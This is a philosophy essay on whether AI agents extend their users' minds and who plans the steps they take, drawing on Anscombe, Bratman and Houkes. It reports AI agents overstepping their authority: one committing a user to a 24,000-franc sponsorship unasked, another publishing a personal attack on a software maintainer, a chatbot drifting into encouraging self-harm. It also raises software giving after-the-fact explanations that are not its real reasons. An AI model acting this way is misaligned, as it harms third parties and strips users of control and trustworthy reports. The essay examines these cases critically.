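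The gardener's AI agent can meet most of the conditions Clark and Chalmers list. Suppose she has it on her phone all day, consults it about everything to do with the garden, and always accepts what it tells her. It is then at least as available as Otto's notebook, and probably quicker to use. Only past endorsement is clearly missing. The address is in the notebook because Otto once accepted it, but the gardener has never considered paying a student ten dollars a visit. On Clark and Chalmers's account, Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks. If the agent's plan were hers in the same way, she would intend to pay the student before she had heard of the student, which is hard to believe.

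A defender of extension could reply that people often become aware of their own ideas only after forming them. Suppose the gardener went to bed worrying about the flowers and woke up with the thought of asking the student. We would say she had worked it out in her sleep, though she wasn't aware of any of the steps. By Clark and Chalmers's argument, if a process in her head would count as her thinking, the same process in software should count too.

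This argument is good, but it covers only the idea. When she wakes up with an idea, she can still decide against it. The AI agent may already have written to the student and promised the money, which nothing in her head could have done while she slept. The analogy with memory and thought works best when the tool gives its plan to the user, but fails when the tool carries out the plan.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, defends a broader kind of extension that he calls "AI-extended agency". He takes the 4E approach, on which thinking depends on the body, takes place in an environment, arises through action and can extend into tools. On his view, a language model stands in an "extension relation" to people, meaning that it forms part of their thinking and acting rather than only influencing them from outside. He regards it as neither a mere instrument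 nor an artificial mind. Its contribution is linguistic, since it responds to words and has no body to move. Noller doesn't attribute autonomy to the machine, and he thinks responsibility has to concern the human and the AI together. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin "midtended" for processes that fall between what a person creates by steering from within and what extends beyond her. A writer who keeps accepting and altering the sentences a language model suggests might be an example.

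Noller's argument that AI systems do more than influence us is weaker than his description of that influence. He says that they change how we act, what we perceive and which possibilities we consider, and takes this as a sign that they are constitutive parts of the world we live and act in. But a good newspaper or a bossy friend can change all of these too, without becoming part of anyone's agency. Adams and Aizawa's objection about the pencil applies more clearly here than it did to Otto, because Clark and Chalmers could at least say what Otto's notebook does and which part of Inga does the same for her.

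Noller also reports critics who think philosophers have been too optimistic about extended minds. Jan Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's feelings and actions from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen argues that many digital systems serve the interests of the companies that run them, whereas writing and the old memory techniques generally served their users. Suppose the gardener's software orders the timer from a shop that pays the software's developers a commission. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they left the question open. Such an entry would be rare for Otto, but the same question could arise every day with software that other people maintain and update.

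### The taxi driver and the busy father

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) accept that AI can extend a person, but only if it performs cognitive tasks as part of the person's own thinking and is not autonomous. They borrow the term "AI-extender" for such a device. The person and the extender together are autonomous. A delivery robot is autonomous by itself, so it is not an extender. They also distinguish an extended agent, who has a device as one of her parts, from a collective of two members. An extended agent does not collaborate with her device, because it is part of her and not a second member.

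One of their examples is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question it while things go well. She finds her way around the city very competently with it but would hardly manage without it. That dependence doesn't by itself show that the app is part of her, since a company director may be just as lost without his secretary. But the example matters because the app already does some modest planning, selecting the streets once the driver supplies a destination. So a tool can choose means and still be a plausible extension of its user, at least while she makes every turn herself and can see a closed road ahead.

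The app differs in this respect from the gardener's AI agent. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler similarly distinguishes autonomous AI, such as a self-driving car, which normally operates independently of a user, from other smart machines, such as many phone apps. A self-driving taxi that took the same streets to the same address would not extend anyone's driving.

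Another example from Telakivi and colleagues is Reko, a busy father who gets an assistant that plans his days, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. It goes well at first, but after a while he feels that his choices come from the device. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he has lost some of his standing as a moral agent, because he no longer chooses freely. They contrast him with Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and wears a helmet that reads them for him. We readily say that Riku together with his helmet is a moral agent in situations where he was not one before, but we would rather describe Reko as a person whom the technology is holding back.

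Their explanation is that the parts of a thinking system and the parts of an agent can differ. Something is part of an agent if it helps give him the abilities that make him one. By this test, the helmet is part of the agent and Reko's assistant isn't. But a person's own brain can also hinder his agency, and the test makes it too easy to disown the parts that do. Telakivi and colleagues describe a woman whose depression leaves her unable to act on what she has decided, but whatever in her brain is responsible is still part of her.

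A better way to tell Reko from the taxi driver is to look at what each device decides. The driver's app chooses streets to a destination that she or her passenger has picked. Reko's assistant advises him on what to give up, so it has begun to affect which goals he pursues as well as how he pursues them. Both could in principle refuse each suggestion, but the driver knows her destination and can tell when the app is taking her somewhere else.

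Wheeler describes a neural network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures, but no longer recognised the cars after researchers changed a few details too small for a person to see. Software may classify things differently from its user, and if it is transparent to her, so that she doesn't notice it while using it, she may find out too late. If it is also part of her mind, its odd classifications become beliefs of hers that she doesn't know she has. Wheeler therefore recommends that smart tools catch the user's attention without interrupting her, as spoken directions from a map app do. He accepts that, if only transparent tools can be part of the mind, such a tool will support her thinking from outside.

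Applying this advice to the AI agent puts a supporter of extension in a difficult position. If the gardener critically assesses each proposal before accepting it, the software fails the condition of automatic endorsement, just as Google on a phone did. If she accepts everything, the software meets the condition, but she then adopts a plan that uses the tap by the side gate without having thought about whose tap it is. Otto can trust his notebook without checking because he checked the information when he wrote it down, whereas the gardener would have to trust that the software had checked.

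The same software could still be part of her thinking in other uses. If she dictates a note each evening about which plants she has watered, and asks for it the next morning, the software serves her as the notebook serves Otto. If it suggests moving the pots into the shade and she does so, it is closer to the taxi driver's app. When it hires the student while she is abroad, it does something that neither her memory nor her hand has done for her.

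## Knowing what one is doing through a tool

A gardener using a watering can knows that she is watering the flowers, and she doesn't learn this by watching the can. If she has left the job to an AI agent and gone abroad, she may have to check her phone to know whether the flowers are being watered. Anscombe held that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to find out. If Anscombe is right, a user who has to look up what her tool is doing lacks both information and a kind of knowledge that is part of acting intentionally.

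### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man working the handle of a pump. If we ask why his arms keep rising and falling, he can answer that he is operating the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he can say he is supplying a house with water. The water is poisoned, and a further "Why?" brings out that he is poisoning the people who live there, whose deaths he thinks will bring world peace. Each answer gives the purpose of the action described in the previous one, so the series runs from means to ends as the man himself connects them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the questions can often continue past anything that is happening now. Bringing about world peace is an intention with which the man pumps, not a description of what he is doing at the pump.

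Many true descriptions of an action never come up in such a series. Carrigan (2023), in *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed*, quotes Anscombe's example of a man sawing a plank, who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He can know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Frey (2023) points out that Anscombe thought we can typically see what other people intend, and can ask them when we are unsure. But the man at the pump doesn't need to look at himself to say what he intends.

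An agent can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by saying "I didn't realise I was doing that", but this doesn't prove that he must know what he is doing when he acts intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two weaknesses in the argument. First, people say they didn't realise something when they had no idea of it at all, so the argument shows only that an agent must have some idea of what he is intentionally doing. Second, the question itself tells the agent what he is doing, so he may know only because he was asked.

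### How far the knowledge reaches

Anscombe begins with the way people know the position of their limbs. Longworth (2019), in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, explains that a woman normally knows her leg is bent without relying on any sign of it, such as a tingle in the knee. But the leg is bent whether or not she knows it. Knowledge of one's own intentional action is different because it helps to bring about that action. Anscombe calls it "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she takes from Aquinas.

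Practical knowledge also sets a standard that the action can fail to meet. If someone says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, we say that she pressed the wrong button, not that she described her action badly. Anscombe borrows a remark from Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus that the mistake in such cases is in the performance, not in the judgement.

She then raises a difficulty that applies to every tool. A man painting a wall yellow may know without looking that his arm is moving, but it seems he has to look to know that the wall is turning yellow. Her answer, as Longworth explains it, distinguishes what the man's knowledge rests on from what makes it possible. He has learned by observation that the tin holds yellow paint and that brushing will put it on the wall. This lets him intend to paint the wall yellow by moving the brush, and when he carries out that intention, he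 knows what he is doing without observing it. In *Practical Knowledge and Acting Together*, Blomberg (2018) gives the example of a cook chopping an onion, who has to keep track of the knife but doesn't watch it to discover what she is doing.

So the man at the pump knows that he is pumping water because he knows what working the handle will do. He doesn't need to know anything about valves. A person using a tool can have practical knowledge of effects far from her hand, provided she knows what will follow from what she does with the tool.

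Many philosophers think this claims too much. According to *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun 2016), recent defenders of Anscombe tend to limit this knowledge to something closer to the agent, such as her intention or what she is trying to do. This is attractive because a leak in the pipe can stop the man from pumping water into the house but can't stop him from trying to. Özaltun objects that this makes agents into bystanders. If a woman knows only what she is trying to do, she has to learn what she has done as anybody else would, and when it matches her intention, she seems merely to have been lucky.

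The dispute is partly about how to read one passage. Anscombe says that she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and asks whether she should have claimed to be writing this only on the condition that her intention was being carried out. She then writes that if the chalk had failed, "my knowledge would have been the same". Some readers take this as her own view, which would mean that practical knowledge doesn't depend on results. Özaltun thinks Anscombe is voicing an objection in order to reject it. If the chalk left no mark, she wrote nothing, so she couldn't have known that she was writing.

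Özaltun compares this with a person who says she will visit a friend, sets out, and gets lost. Her statement turned out to be false, but she didn't lie or misjudge any evidence. A sensible critic would say she should have taken a map. She failed to know that she would visit her friend because she failed to do it.

Özaltun is right that practical knowledge, when someone has it, is knowledge of what happens. But people don't necessarily have it whenever they succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who makes a jump she couldn't normally manage, partly because she is optimistic. Her thought that she will make it is true, and having the thought helps her succeed, but it isn't knowledge.

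### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample to the knowledge requirement is a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. The man neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. But Davidson says that if he is producing ten copies, he is doing so intentionally. Markus Kneer reports that philosophers have almost universally rejected the requirement, mainly because of this example.

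One reply relies on the grammar of "is making". A person can be crossing a road and never get across, so a man can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the reply, this covers the ordinary case, in which he can check the copies and make more if some are too faint. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying contest, he may well not know that he is making ten, but according to the reply, ten legible copies would then depend too much on luck for him to have made them intentionally. Kirley (2022) argues in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that this defence of Anscombe fails.

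A case from John Schwenkler is harder for Anscombe's defenders to answer. A man is filling a cistern to poison a household. He knows that several cisterns around him are broken, but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He is in full control of what he is doing, and it makes sense to ask him why he is filling the cistern, but the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it. He could so easily have been wrong that his belief isn't knowledge.

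This is a good counterexample to the strict requirement, but there are several weaker requirements. Davidson required only that an agent know what he is doing under at least one description, and the man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing. Other philosophers require belief instead of knowledge, or knowledge of basic actions only, or say that agents normally know what they are doing. The "normally" version is the most useful here, because under it the man can fill his cistern intentionally and his uncertainty is a departure from the usual case. A requirement restricted to basic actions would not cover using the pump, or anything else that people do with tools.

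The point about "is making" also applies to tools that run for weeks. A woman who breaks off from a letter to cook a snack is still writing the letter, in a broad sense, because she thinks of herself as writing it and this will bring her back to the desk. The gardener can say from her hotel in mid-August that she is keeping the flowers alive, but nothing has to bring her back to the job, because the timer keeps the water coming. If the timer fails, the software may look for another way to keep them alive.

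### The director who never sees the site

Anscombe's most extreme example of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building "purely by giving orders", without seeing it or receiving any reports. He has to imagine what an ordinary director would see, and Anscombe admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman. Someone who is only speculating about how to build a house can leave points open, but this man "must settle everything in a right order". Anscombe says that his practical knowledge means, first and foremost, that he can say what the house is like.

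The director never touches a brick, so what makes his knowledge practical can't be anything he does with his hands. Özaltun explains it by saying that the agent is whoever settles what to do next. The director does this by deciding how each of the workmen's tasks, such as carrying doors and pillars, serves the next. Each order has to suit the stage the house has reached, so that obeying the orders one after another produces this particular house. Talking informatively about the roof, then the doors, then the foundations wouldn't be enough.

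An objector will say that the director knows only what the house is like if the builders have obeyed him. Özaltun answers, as she did about the blackboard, that when they have obeyed, the house is the way it is because he ordered it so, and he isn't like someone whose daydream happens to come true. This answer is less convincing for builders than for chalk, which can break but can't decide to write something else. If a bricklayer puts the door on the wrong side, the mistake is in the bricklayer's performance, and there may have been nothing wrong with the director's.

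Philosophers also disagree about who has the knowledge. Stoutland (2008) argues that some social groups have intentions and beliefs of their own. According to Blomberg, Stoutland suggests that the whole team builds the house intentionally and knows that it is doing so. Blomberg replies that, if intentional action requires practical knowledge, the action is the director's alone, and the chain of command extends what he can do. He compares giving orders to trustworthy employees with using one's own hands, or tools one is skilled with. The comparison is fair as long as the workers do exactly what the director says.

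Suppose instead that he orders a house for four people, on this plot and within this budget, and lets the builders choose the design. If they are reliable, he may still know without looking that they are building a house. But he can't say what the house is like, because even a superhuman imagination could only guess at a design that somebody else is choosing. He might guess well if he has worked with the foreman for years. But if he expects a pitched roof and gets a flat one, the mistake is in his judgement, whereas if he had ordered a pitched roof, it would be in the performance. By Theophrastus's test, then, he has practical knowledge only of what his orders specify, and he has to predict or find out the rest.

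This is a matter of degree, since no real director decides where every nail goes. The builders still have practical knowledge of what the house will be like, because they are the ones deciding.

### Passing the buck

If a planning tool chooses the design, it is less clear that anyone has this knowledge. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney (2025) describe a man sketching a robot who can say why he is moving his pencil the way he is. He then has an AI tool generate the robot's arm, and when somebody asks why he shaded it that way, he can only answer that this is how the AI rendered it. Zhang and Varshney conclude that he has less practical knowledge than before. They contrast the tool with watercolour, which bleeds unpredictably but whose effects he could still explain through his technique.

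Drawing on Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, they name two obstacles to explaining the shading. The software may be too complex for anyone to follow. Even a complete account of how it works might not give a reason that connects with what the sketcher wanted, much as an account of someone's nerves and muscles doesn't tell us why she waved.

A watercolour painter can explain why he wetted the paper, but not why the blue stopped exactly where it did. Similarly, the sketcher can explain why he asked for a robot's arm, but not why the shadow falls below the elbow. The cases differ because water and pigment completely account for the exact edge of the blue, so nobody expects the painter to have a reason for it. The shading looks chosen to suit the picture, so it makes sense to ask for a reason, but the sketcher isn't the one who could give it.

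People often lack reasons of this kind when they work with others, and it does them no harm. Laurence (2011), in *An Anscombian approach to collective action*, holds that people act together if and only if the same action gives all of them their reason for what they do. Longworth quotes his example of a gang robbing a bank, with a driver waiting outside, a safecracker listening to the safe and several men filling sacks. Each man does his part because they are robbing the bank. Laurence contrasts them with strangers who happen to do much the same things at the same moment, each for himself.

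Not everyone in such a group has to know the whole plan, but some suitably placed member must know, without observation, what the group is trying to do. The others can defer to somebody who knows, or, as Laurence puts it, pass "the epistemic buck". Zhang and Varshney illustrate this with a ship in a storm. A sailor hauling on a line may not know the whole plan, but she can explain her hauling by what the ship is doing, and the captain knows that they are heading for harbour.

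The sailors in this example defer to the person who set the course. The gardener's position is closer to the captain's. She knows the purpose but not how somebody else has turned it into tasks. In Laurence's own version of the ship, which Blomberg describes, the captain gives an order and the first mate works out lower-level orders for the crew. We can explain what the ship is doing by combining what the captain, the mate and the crew each know without observation. The captain can leave the details to the mate because the mate knows them.

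Zhang and Varshney say that a user can't defer to an AI system in this way because the system lacks consciousness and so can't take part in giving and receiving reasons. They do little to support this premise, and they list whether AI could be a genuine "other" as a topic for future work. Even if no AI system is conscious, they would still need to show that people can defer only to a conscious being.

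Zhang and Varshney rely partly on Sebastian Rödl's view that people who act together must each be aware of the other's awareness of what they are doing. That may be true of acting together, but deferring to someone seems to require less. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug at two in the morning because the chart says so. If someone asks why it has to be at two, she can say that the doctor knows, although the doctor has gone home and has never heard of her. The nurse still knows what she is doing, even though she and the doctor don't recognise each other as partners.

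The doctor is conscious. To see whether this matters, imagine a first mate who answers every question about his orders correctly, and changes them when the reasons for them change, but turns out to have no experiences. It is hard to believe that this would make the captain wrong to have left the details to him. A defender of Zhang and Varshney could say that such a mate would only behave as if he knew things. But that assumes knowledge requires consciousness, which Zhang and Varshney assert without argument.

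The example suggests a different condition, that the reason the mate gives must be the reason that produced the order. Software may not meet this condition. If the gardener asks it why the water comes on at six, it may compose a sensible answer that had nothing to do with the original choice. She can partly test for this without a theory of consciousness. If the software's answer is that less water evaporates at six, it should choose a different hour when asked about a bed in deep shade, where evaporation hardly matters. She shouldn't defer to software whose explanations fail such tests, whether or not it is conscious.

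### Shopping lists and records

While she is away, the gardener may not know what the steps are, for instance that a timer opens the tap at six in the morning. She may not know the reasons for them, such as the lower evaporation. She may also not know whether the steps are happening, since the timer's battery may be flat. A person can lack one of these kinds of knowledge and still have the others. The man with the carbon paper knows what he is doing to the page and why, but not whether it is working. The sketcher can see every line of the shading but doesn't know the reason for it.

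The gardener does know, without checking, that she is having the flowers watered. She can also infer that water is reaching them, because the software has been reliable. Sarah Paul has argued that we know all our own actions in this way, by a quick, unconscious inference from what we intend and how reliably we carry it out. If so, the gardener's knowledge isn't very different in kind from that of the man at the pump. But her sister, who knows about the request and the software's record, could draw the same conclusion. Blomberg raises a similar problem for accounts that rest practical knowledge on reliability alone, since practical knowledge was supposed to be something only an insider has.

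Zhang and Varshney relay the advice that people should learn to do every step of a process before they automate it. If the gardener has watered by hand through several dry summers, she will probably understand the reason for watering at six in the morning. But that experience won't tell her which steps the software has chosen this year, or whether the tap is running.

The gardener could find out by reading the software's log. Anscombe's best-known example shows what kind of knowledge this would give her. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he comes out with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written down butter, the mistake is in the record. The log is like the detective's record. If the log lists the timer as set for six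 when it is set for eight, the log is wrong. So reading the log gives the gardener second-hand observation, however detailed it is.

People who work with AI agents professionally seem to be in much the same position. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, combined interviews with a survey of 115 people. It found that their understanding of how agents behave was uneven and mostly limited to what they could observe, such as outputs, changes and reasoning traces. They decided what to permit using rules of thumb about scope, risk, familiarity and how well the task suited the agent, without fully assessing what the agent was about to do.

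An explanation from the software might do better than a log, because learning from what others tell us can differ from learning by watching them. In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor says to a patient in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is expressing her intention, giving the nurse an order and informing the patient. Longworth asks whether the patient's knowledge could be non-observational, like the doctor's. The patient has to hear the words, but perhaps hearing them only gives him access to the doctor's grounds for what she says and is not one of his own grounds. Longworth is cautiously optimistic about this proposal.

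Even a truthful explanation of the watering won't give the gardener practical knowledge. The software would first need to have non-observational knowledge to pass on, and Zhang and Varshney deny that it does. Moreover, the patient's knowledge, however he comes by it, does nothing to get him to the operating theatre, whereas the doctor's knowledge does. Like the patient, a gardener who reads the explanation would be well informed about something that someone or something else has settled.

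A plan that the gardener reads beforehand is more promising, because a plan can work like a shopping list. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that they objected to unauthorised action rather than to incorrect output. It recommends that users always know what the agent is about to do and be able to refuse. But knowing what something is about to do can be mere prediction, as when we know that a kettle is about to boil. If the software waters at six because the gardener has read and accepted the plan, her knowledge that it will do so helps to bring the watering about, but if it would have gone ahead whatever she thought, her knowledge is only a prediction.

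## Who works out the means to the user's end

A gardener who reads and accepts her software's watering plan no longer works out for herself how to keep the flowers alive. Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how people normally get from an end to the steps that serve it. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, extended the idea of a plan to cover the people who design tools as well as those who use them. All three philosophers assume that some person decides on each step.

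### Plans with gaps

Davidson explained an action by what the agent wanted and believed. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started instead from intentions about the future and treated them as elements of partial plans. Suppose a woman decides in March to visit her sister in Lisbon in June. Her plan is partial because she has settled on the end but left steps for later, such as choosing a flight and perhaps the week.

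In a later essay, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman writes that partial plans pose problems of means, filter the solutions and guide action. Because the woman intends to go to Lisbon, she now has to find a way of getting there, which she didn't have to do in February. If she has already agreed to teach on the first Monday in June, that plan rules out the flights leaving that day before she starts comparing prices.

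Planning in this way also saves effort. Once the woman has settled on Lisbon, she doesn't need to weigh it against Oslo every morning. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses this idea in a design for a rational agent with limited resources for thinking. A major role of the agent's plans is to restrict how much further reasoning it must do.

Bratman holds that planners should meet norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability. Consistency requires that a person could carry out all her plans together, given what she believes. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of someone who intends to take a train at eight in the evening and to be at a concert across town at the same time. Means-end coherence requires a planner to settle on adequate means in time. A woman planning to visit Lisbon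 can leave the choice of flight open in March, but if she still has no way of getting there on the eve of the visit, and isn't looking for one, her plans are incoherent.

Stability requires a planner not to reopen a question she has settled without a good reason. According to a review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks that people who disregard demands like these show incompetence at practical reasoning, which need not be a moral fault.

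These norms apply to one person's plans. The woman may ask a travel agent which airline is best, but on this view the answer becomes part of her plan only when she adopts it.

### Plans that come with the tool

Few people work out for themselves how to drive a car. Most learn a ready-made use plan, which *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* (Houkes 2008) defines as a series of actions, including deliberate handling of an artefact, that someone considers for achieving a goal. Drivers can fasten the seat belt and check the fuel in either order, but they have to press the clutch before they change gear. The goal determines which steps matter, so someone who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage can leave the hand brake on.

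On this account, using an artefact means carrying out a use plan for it. Designing means constructing a use plan and communicating it, usually to other people. Designers often also have to describe a new object, but Houkes treats that as optional, because someone can design a new use for existing things. Designers communicate the plan through manuals, advertisements and training, and through the shape of the object. For example, people can see from a cup's handle where to hold it.

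*Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003) describes what the user still has to do when a designer has worked out the plan. In its example, John wants dry hair. He believes that a blow-dryer will dry it, that there is electricity and that he has the necessary skill. He carries out the plan, checks the result, and then stops, continues, gives up or fetches a towel. John needn't consciously think all this, since Vermaas and Houkes are reconstructing what a rational user would believe and do. The designer has settled the steps, from plugging in the dryer to putting it away, while John has chosen the goal, preferred this plan to the towel, checked the circumstances and performed each step.

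Houkes and Vermaas judge use plans by their practical rationality, which includes at least effectiveness and efficiency, and also ask whether a use is proper. In *Produced to Use* (2009), they define proper use as carrying out a socially established plan, typically one that recognised designers made and communicated. A use can meet either standard without the other. One of the two philosophers found that the noise of a blow-dryer soothes a baby, and using it for that is rational but improper. Drying one's hair with one in the shower is neither rational nor proper. Someone who follows the manual exactly is using the tool properly, but can only hope that the designer's plan is a good one.

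Who is at fault for a bad step depends partly on who chose it and whom they told. In one of Houkes's examples, a driver trades in her car for the same model with a catalytic converter but keeps filling it with leaded fuel, which clogs the converter. The car's poor performance is her fault if the manufacturer told her about the change, but not if she had no way of knowing.

### Beer for slugs

People often use products in ways the designers didn't intend. Gardeners, not brewers, discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables. Critics can therefore object that an account in which designers construct the use plans covers only users who follow those plans.

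Houkes replies that designer and user are roles, and that one person can play both. A gardener who works out how to use beer against slugs and tells her neighbours has constructed and communicated a use plan, so she is its designer. A gardener who keeps the trick to herself is a borderline case.

This reply succeeds, but it makes the creative user a designer by definition, so the account no longer implies that use plans come from professionals. Houkes explains the role of professionals as a social fact, in that societies divide labour and privilege the plans of people who design for a living, even when an amateur's plan works just as well.

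*Use Plans* (2020) discusses a different criticism, that the account has trouble with people who respond to a situation instead of following a plan. John moves the dryer towards whichever patch of hair feels damp, and no manual can specify where that will be. Even if he improvises every movement, John is still the one deciding where to point the dryer.

In both accounts, a person settles every step. For Bratman this is the planner, and for Houkes and Vermaas a designer or an inventive user. The same is true of tools that run by themselves. The sprinkler comes on at night because the gardener chose a reading and an engineer decided that this reading would open the valve. Houkes and Vermaas come closest to a tool that plans when they remark that, in a sense, we even use taxi drivers to get from the airport to a hotel. They offer this as an odd consequence of one definition of an artefact. Here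 too a person works out the means, since the driver chooses the streets.

### When the tool fills in the rest

An AI agent also comes with a use plan. The user describes what she wants, gives the software access to the accounts it needs and looks at the result. But this plan doesn't include the steps that will keep the flowers alive. The developers never considered the flower bed, so they had no plan to give the gardener for it. The software works out the steps and carries them out for her.

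Houkes's reply about creative use doesn't restrict who can be a designer, but Houkes explains designing in terms of the designer's beliefs and intentions, so the software qualifies only if it has some. When it tells the gardener how to peg shade cloth over the bed, it does produce and communicate a use plan for the cloth. But when it orders a tap timer without telling anyone, it doesn't meet the condition that a designer communicate the plan.

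Houkes also expects designers to guarantee that their use plans are rational. An AI agent's developers can't guarantee a plan that doesn't exist yet, and at most they can say that the software usually produces good ones. Houkes observes that users rely less on the designer's guarantee as they gain experience. The owner of a five-year-old car, for example, trusts it because she has been driving it. The owner of an AI agent gains experience too, but if it has kept her flowers healthy for five summers, she still knows little about how it would arrange a conference.

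The user also loses a chance to object. When she carries out somebody else's use plan, she can consider each step before she takes it. If a sprinkler manual told the gardener to install a pump for 3,000 dollars, she would refuse, because she has other plans for the money. This may be why effectiveness and efficiency can seem sufficient as standards for a use plan. Houkes leaves out safety and politeness as a first approximation, which does little harm with a blow-dryer, because John can bring his other concerns to every step. A planning tool can take a step before anyone with those concerns knows about it.

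### A speaking slot at Davos

Cade Metz's March 2026 report for the New York Times, reprinted in the Star's *AI agents* (2026), describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, used an AI agent. One evening in January, he asked it to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos. While he slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated.

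After a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, the agent succeeded. But it had also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

| Part of the plan | Content | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
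| End | a speech at the forum | Heyneman |
| First means | asking an AI agent to arrange it | Heyneman |
| Subplans | finding people connected with the forum, texting them, negotiating | the agent |
| Deviation | agreeing to a sponsorship of 24,000 francs | the agent |

Metz writes that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions, whereas Yao writes that it went beyond them. Neither quotes the request. If Heyneman told the agent not to spend money, it broke a limit he had set. If he didn't mention money, it filled a gap in his plan in a way he would never have chosen. A clearer request would help prevent a repeat only in the second case.

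Judged only by its end, the agent's plan worked until the bill for the sponsorship arrived. John checks that there is electricity before he dries his hair, but the agent didn't make the equivalent check that Heyneman could afford the sponsorship. Heyneman knew he couldn't, but he was asleep when the agent agreed to it.

### Drift, tools and collaboration

Yao wants courts to decide cases like this one based on how the person and the system divided the planning. In pure tool use, such as using a calculator, the person controls every step and decides what to do with the result. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets the goal and the system works out the steps. These roles can also be reversed, as when lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the system changes its own subgoals until it no longer follows any plan the user endorsed.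 Yao's main example is a chatbot companion that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked it to. Yao doesn't claim that any of these systems is a genuine partner.

To classify a harmful step, Yao would have a court put four questions to the system's log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of declared subgoals or operations connect that goal to the harmful step?
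- Was the step within the permissions that the system had?
- Did the system cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally significant?

Yao classifies the Davos sponsorship as collaborative planning, provided the log shows that the agent chose it as a means of getting Heyneman to the forum. The missing confirmation was a serious failure, but it doesn't make this a case of drift.

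This conflicts with Yao's own definition of drift, which includes starting unvetted operations without a confirmation step. The four questions improve on that definition because they separate a bad route to the user's goal from a goal the user never had. In another of Yao's cases, an operator reportedly let a coding agent find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog. After a software maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Yao treats the original delegation as collaboration and writing the attack as a shift towards drift. Publishing it without review was then a failure of the same kind as the Davos agreement.

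The second question is hard to answer because almost anything can be described as a means. For example, attacking a maintainer could be described as a way of getting him to accept some code. Yao uses the subgoals in the log to settle the question, but a recorded subgoal may have had little to do with why the software took the step.

The classification matters because Yao matches each type with existing legal rules, mainly American ones. An employer who controls how work is done is generally liable for harm caused by the methods, while a client who hires an independent contractor to produce a result and leaves the methods to him generally isn't. Heyneman is more like the client. Yao concludes that Heyneman's request shouldn't count as authorising a five-figure commitment, and that the developer may be liable if the agent lacked spending caps or confirmation steps. Heyneman would share the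 fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

The comparison with a contractor is imperfect. A homeowner can sue a builder who floods the house next door, but Heyneman can't sue software, so Yao has to pass the liability on to the companies behind it. The test also gives users some reason to pay less attention, because they have less to answer for when they control less of the method. Yao's rule about blanket authority only partly corrects this.

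### Whether the end brings the means with it

Before he went to bed, Heyneman had met the demand for means-end coherence. He intended to speak at Davos and had settled on asking his agent as the means. Coherence requires a planner to have some adequate means, but he needn't accept whichever one turns up. Even if the sponsorship had been the only way onto the stage, he could have stayed coherent by giving up the speech, as Aristotle's doctor gives up when a step requires money he can't get. The agent agreed to the sponsorship before Heyneman could make that choice.

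Authorising an end must authorise some means to it, or nobody could delegate anything, but it doesn't authorise every means. Heyneman has little reason to complain that the agent wrote to strangers, since it was unlikely to get him a speaking slot otherwise.

I think a request should cover the steps that someone making it would expect, and the agent should ask again before doing anything both costly and unexpected. I think this rule is better than one that authorises whatever the user would have approved if asked, because the agent may not know the facts that approval depends on, such as the user's bank balance. Likely approval also isn't the same as permission, since a neighbour who borrows a ladder because its owner would have said yes has still taken it without permission. Yao's rule is broader and requires confirmation for any step that affects third parties. Read literally, it would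 have required Heyneman to stay up and approve every text message the agent sent that night, because each one affected a third party.

It is less clear how consistency applies. Heyneman couldn't afford the sponsorship, but he never intended to pay for it, so his own intentions could have been consistent. The conflict was between his plans and a step in the agent's plan. Bratman's norm applies to a single planner's plans, so a conflict like this can arise even if no one reasoned inconsistently. To avoid it, the user has to tell the agent about his other plans, or the agent has to show him the step.

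Andrew Lee, whose company made Heyneman's agent, told CBS News that problems with such software can arise when a user gives it conflicting instructions. The agent then has to resolve a conflict that the user could have settled quickly.

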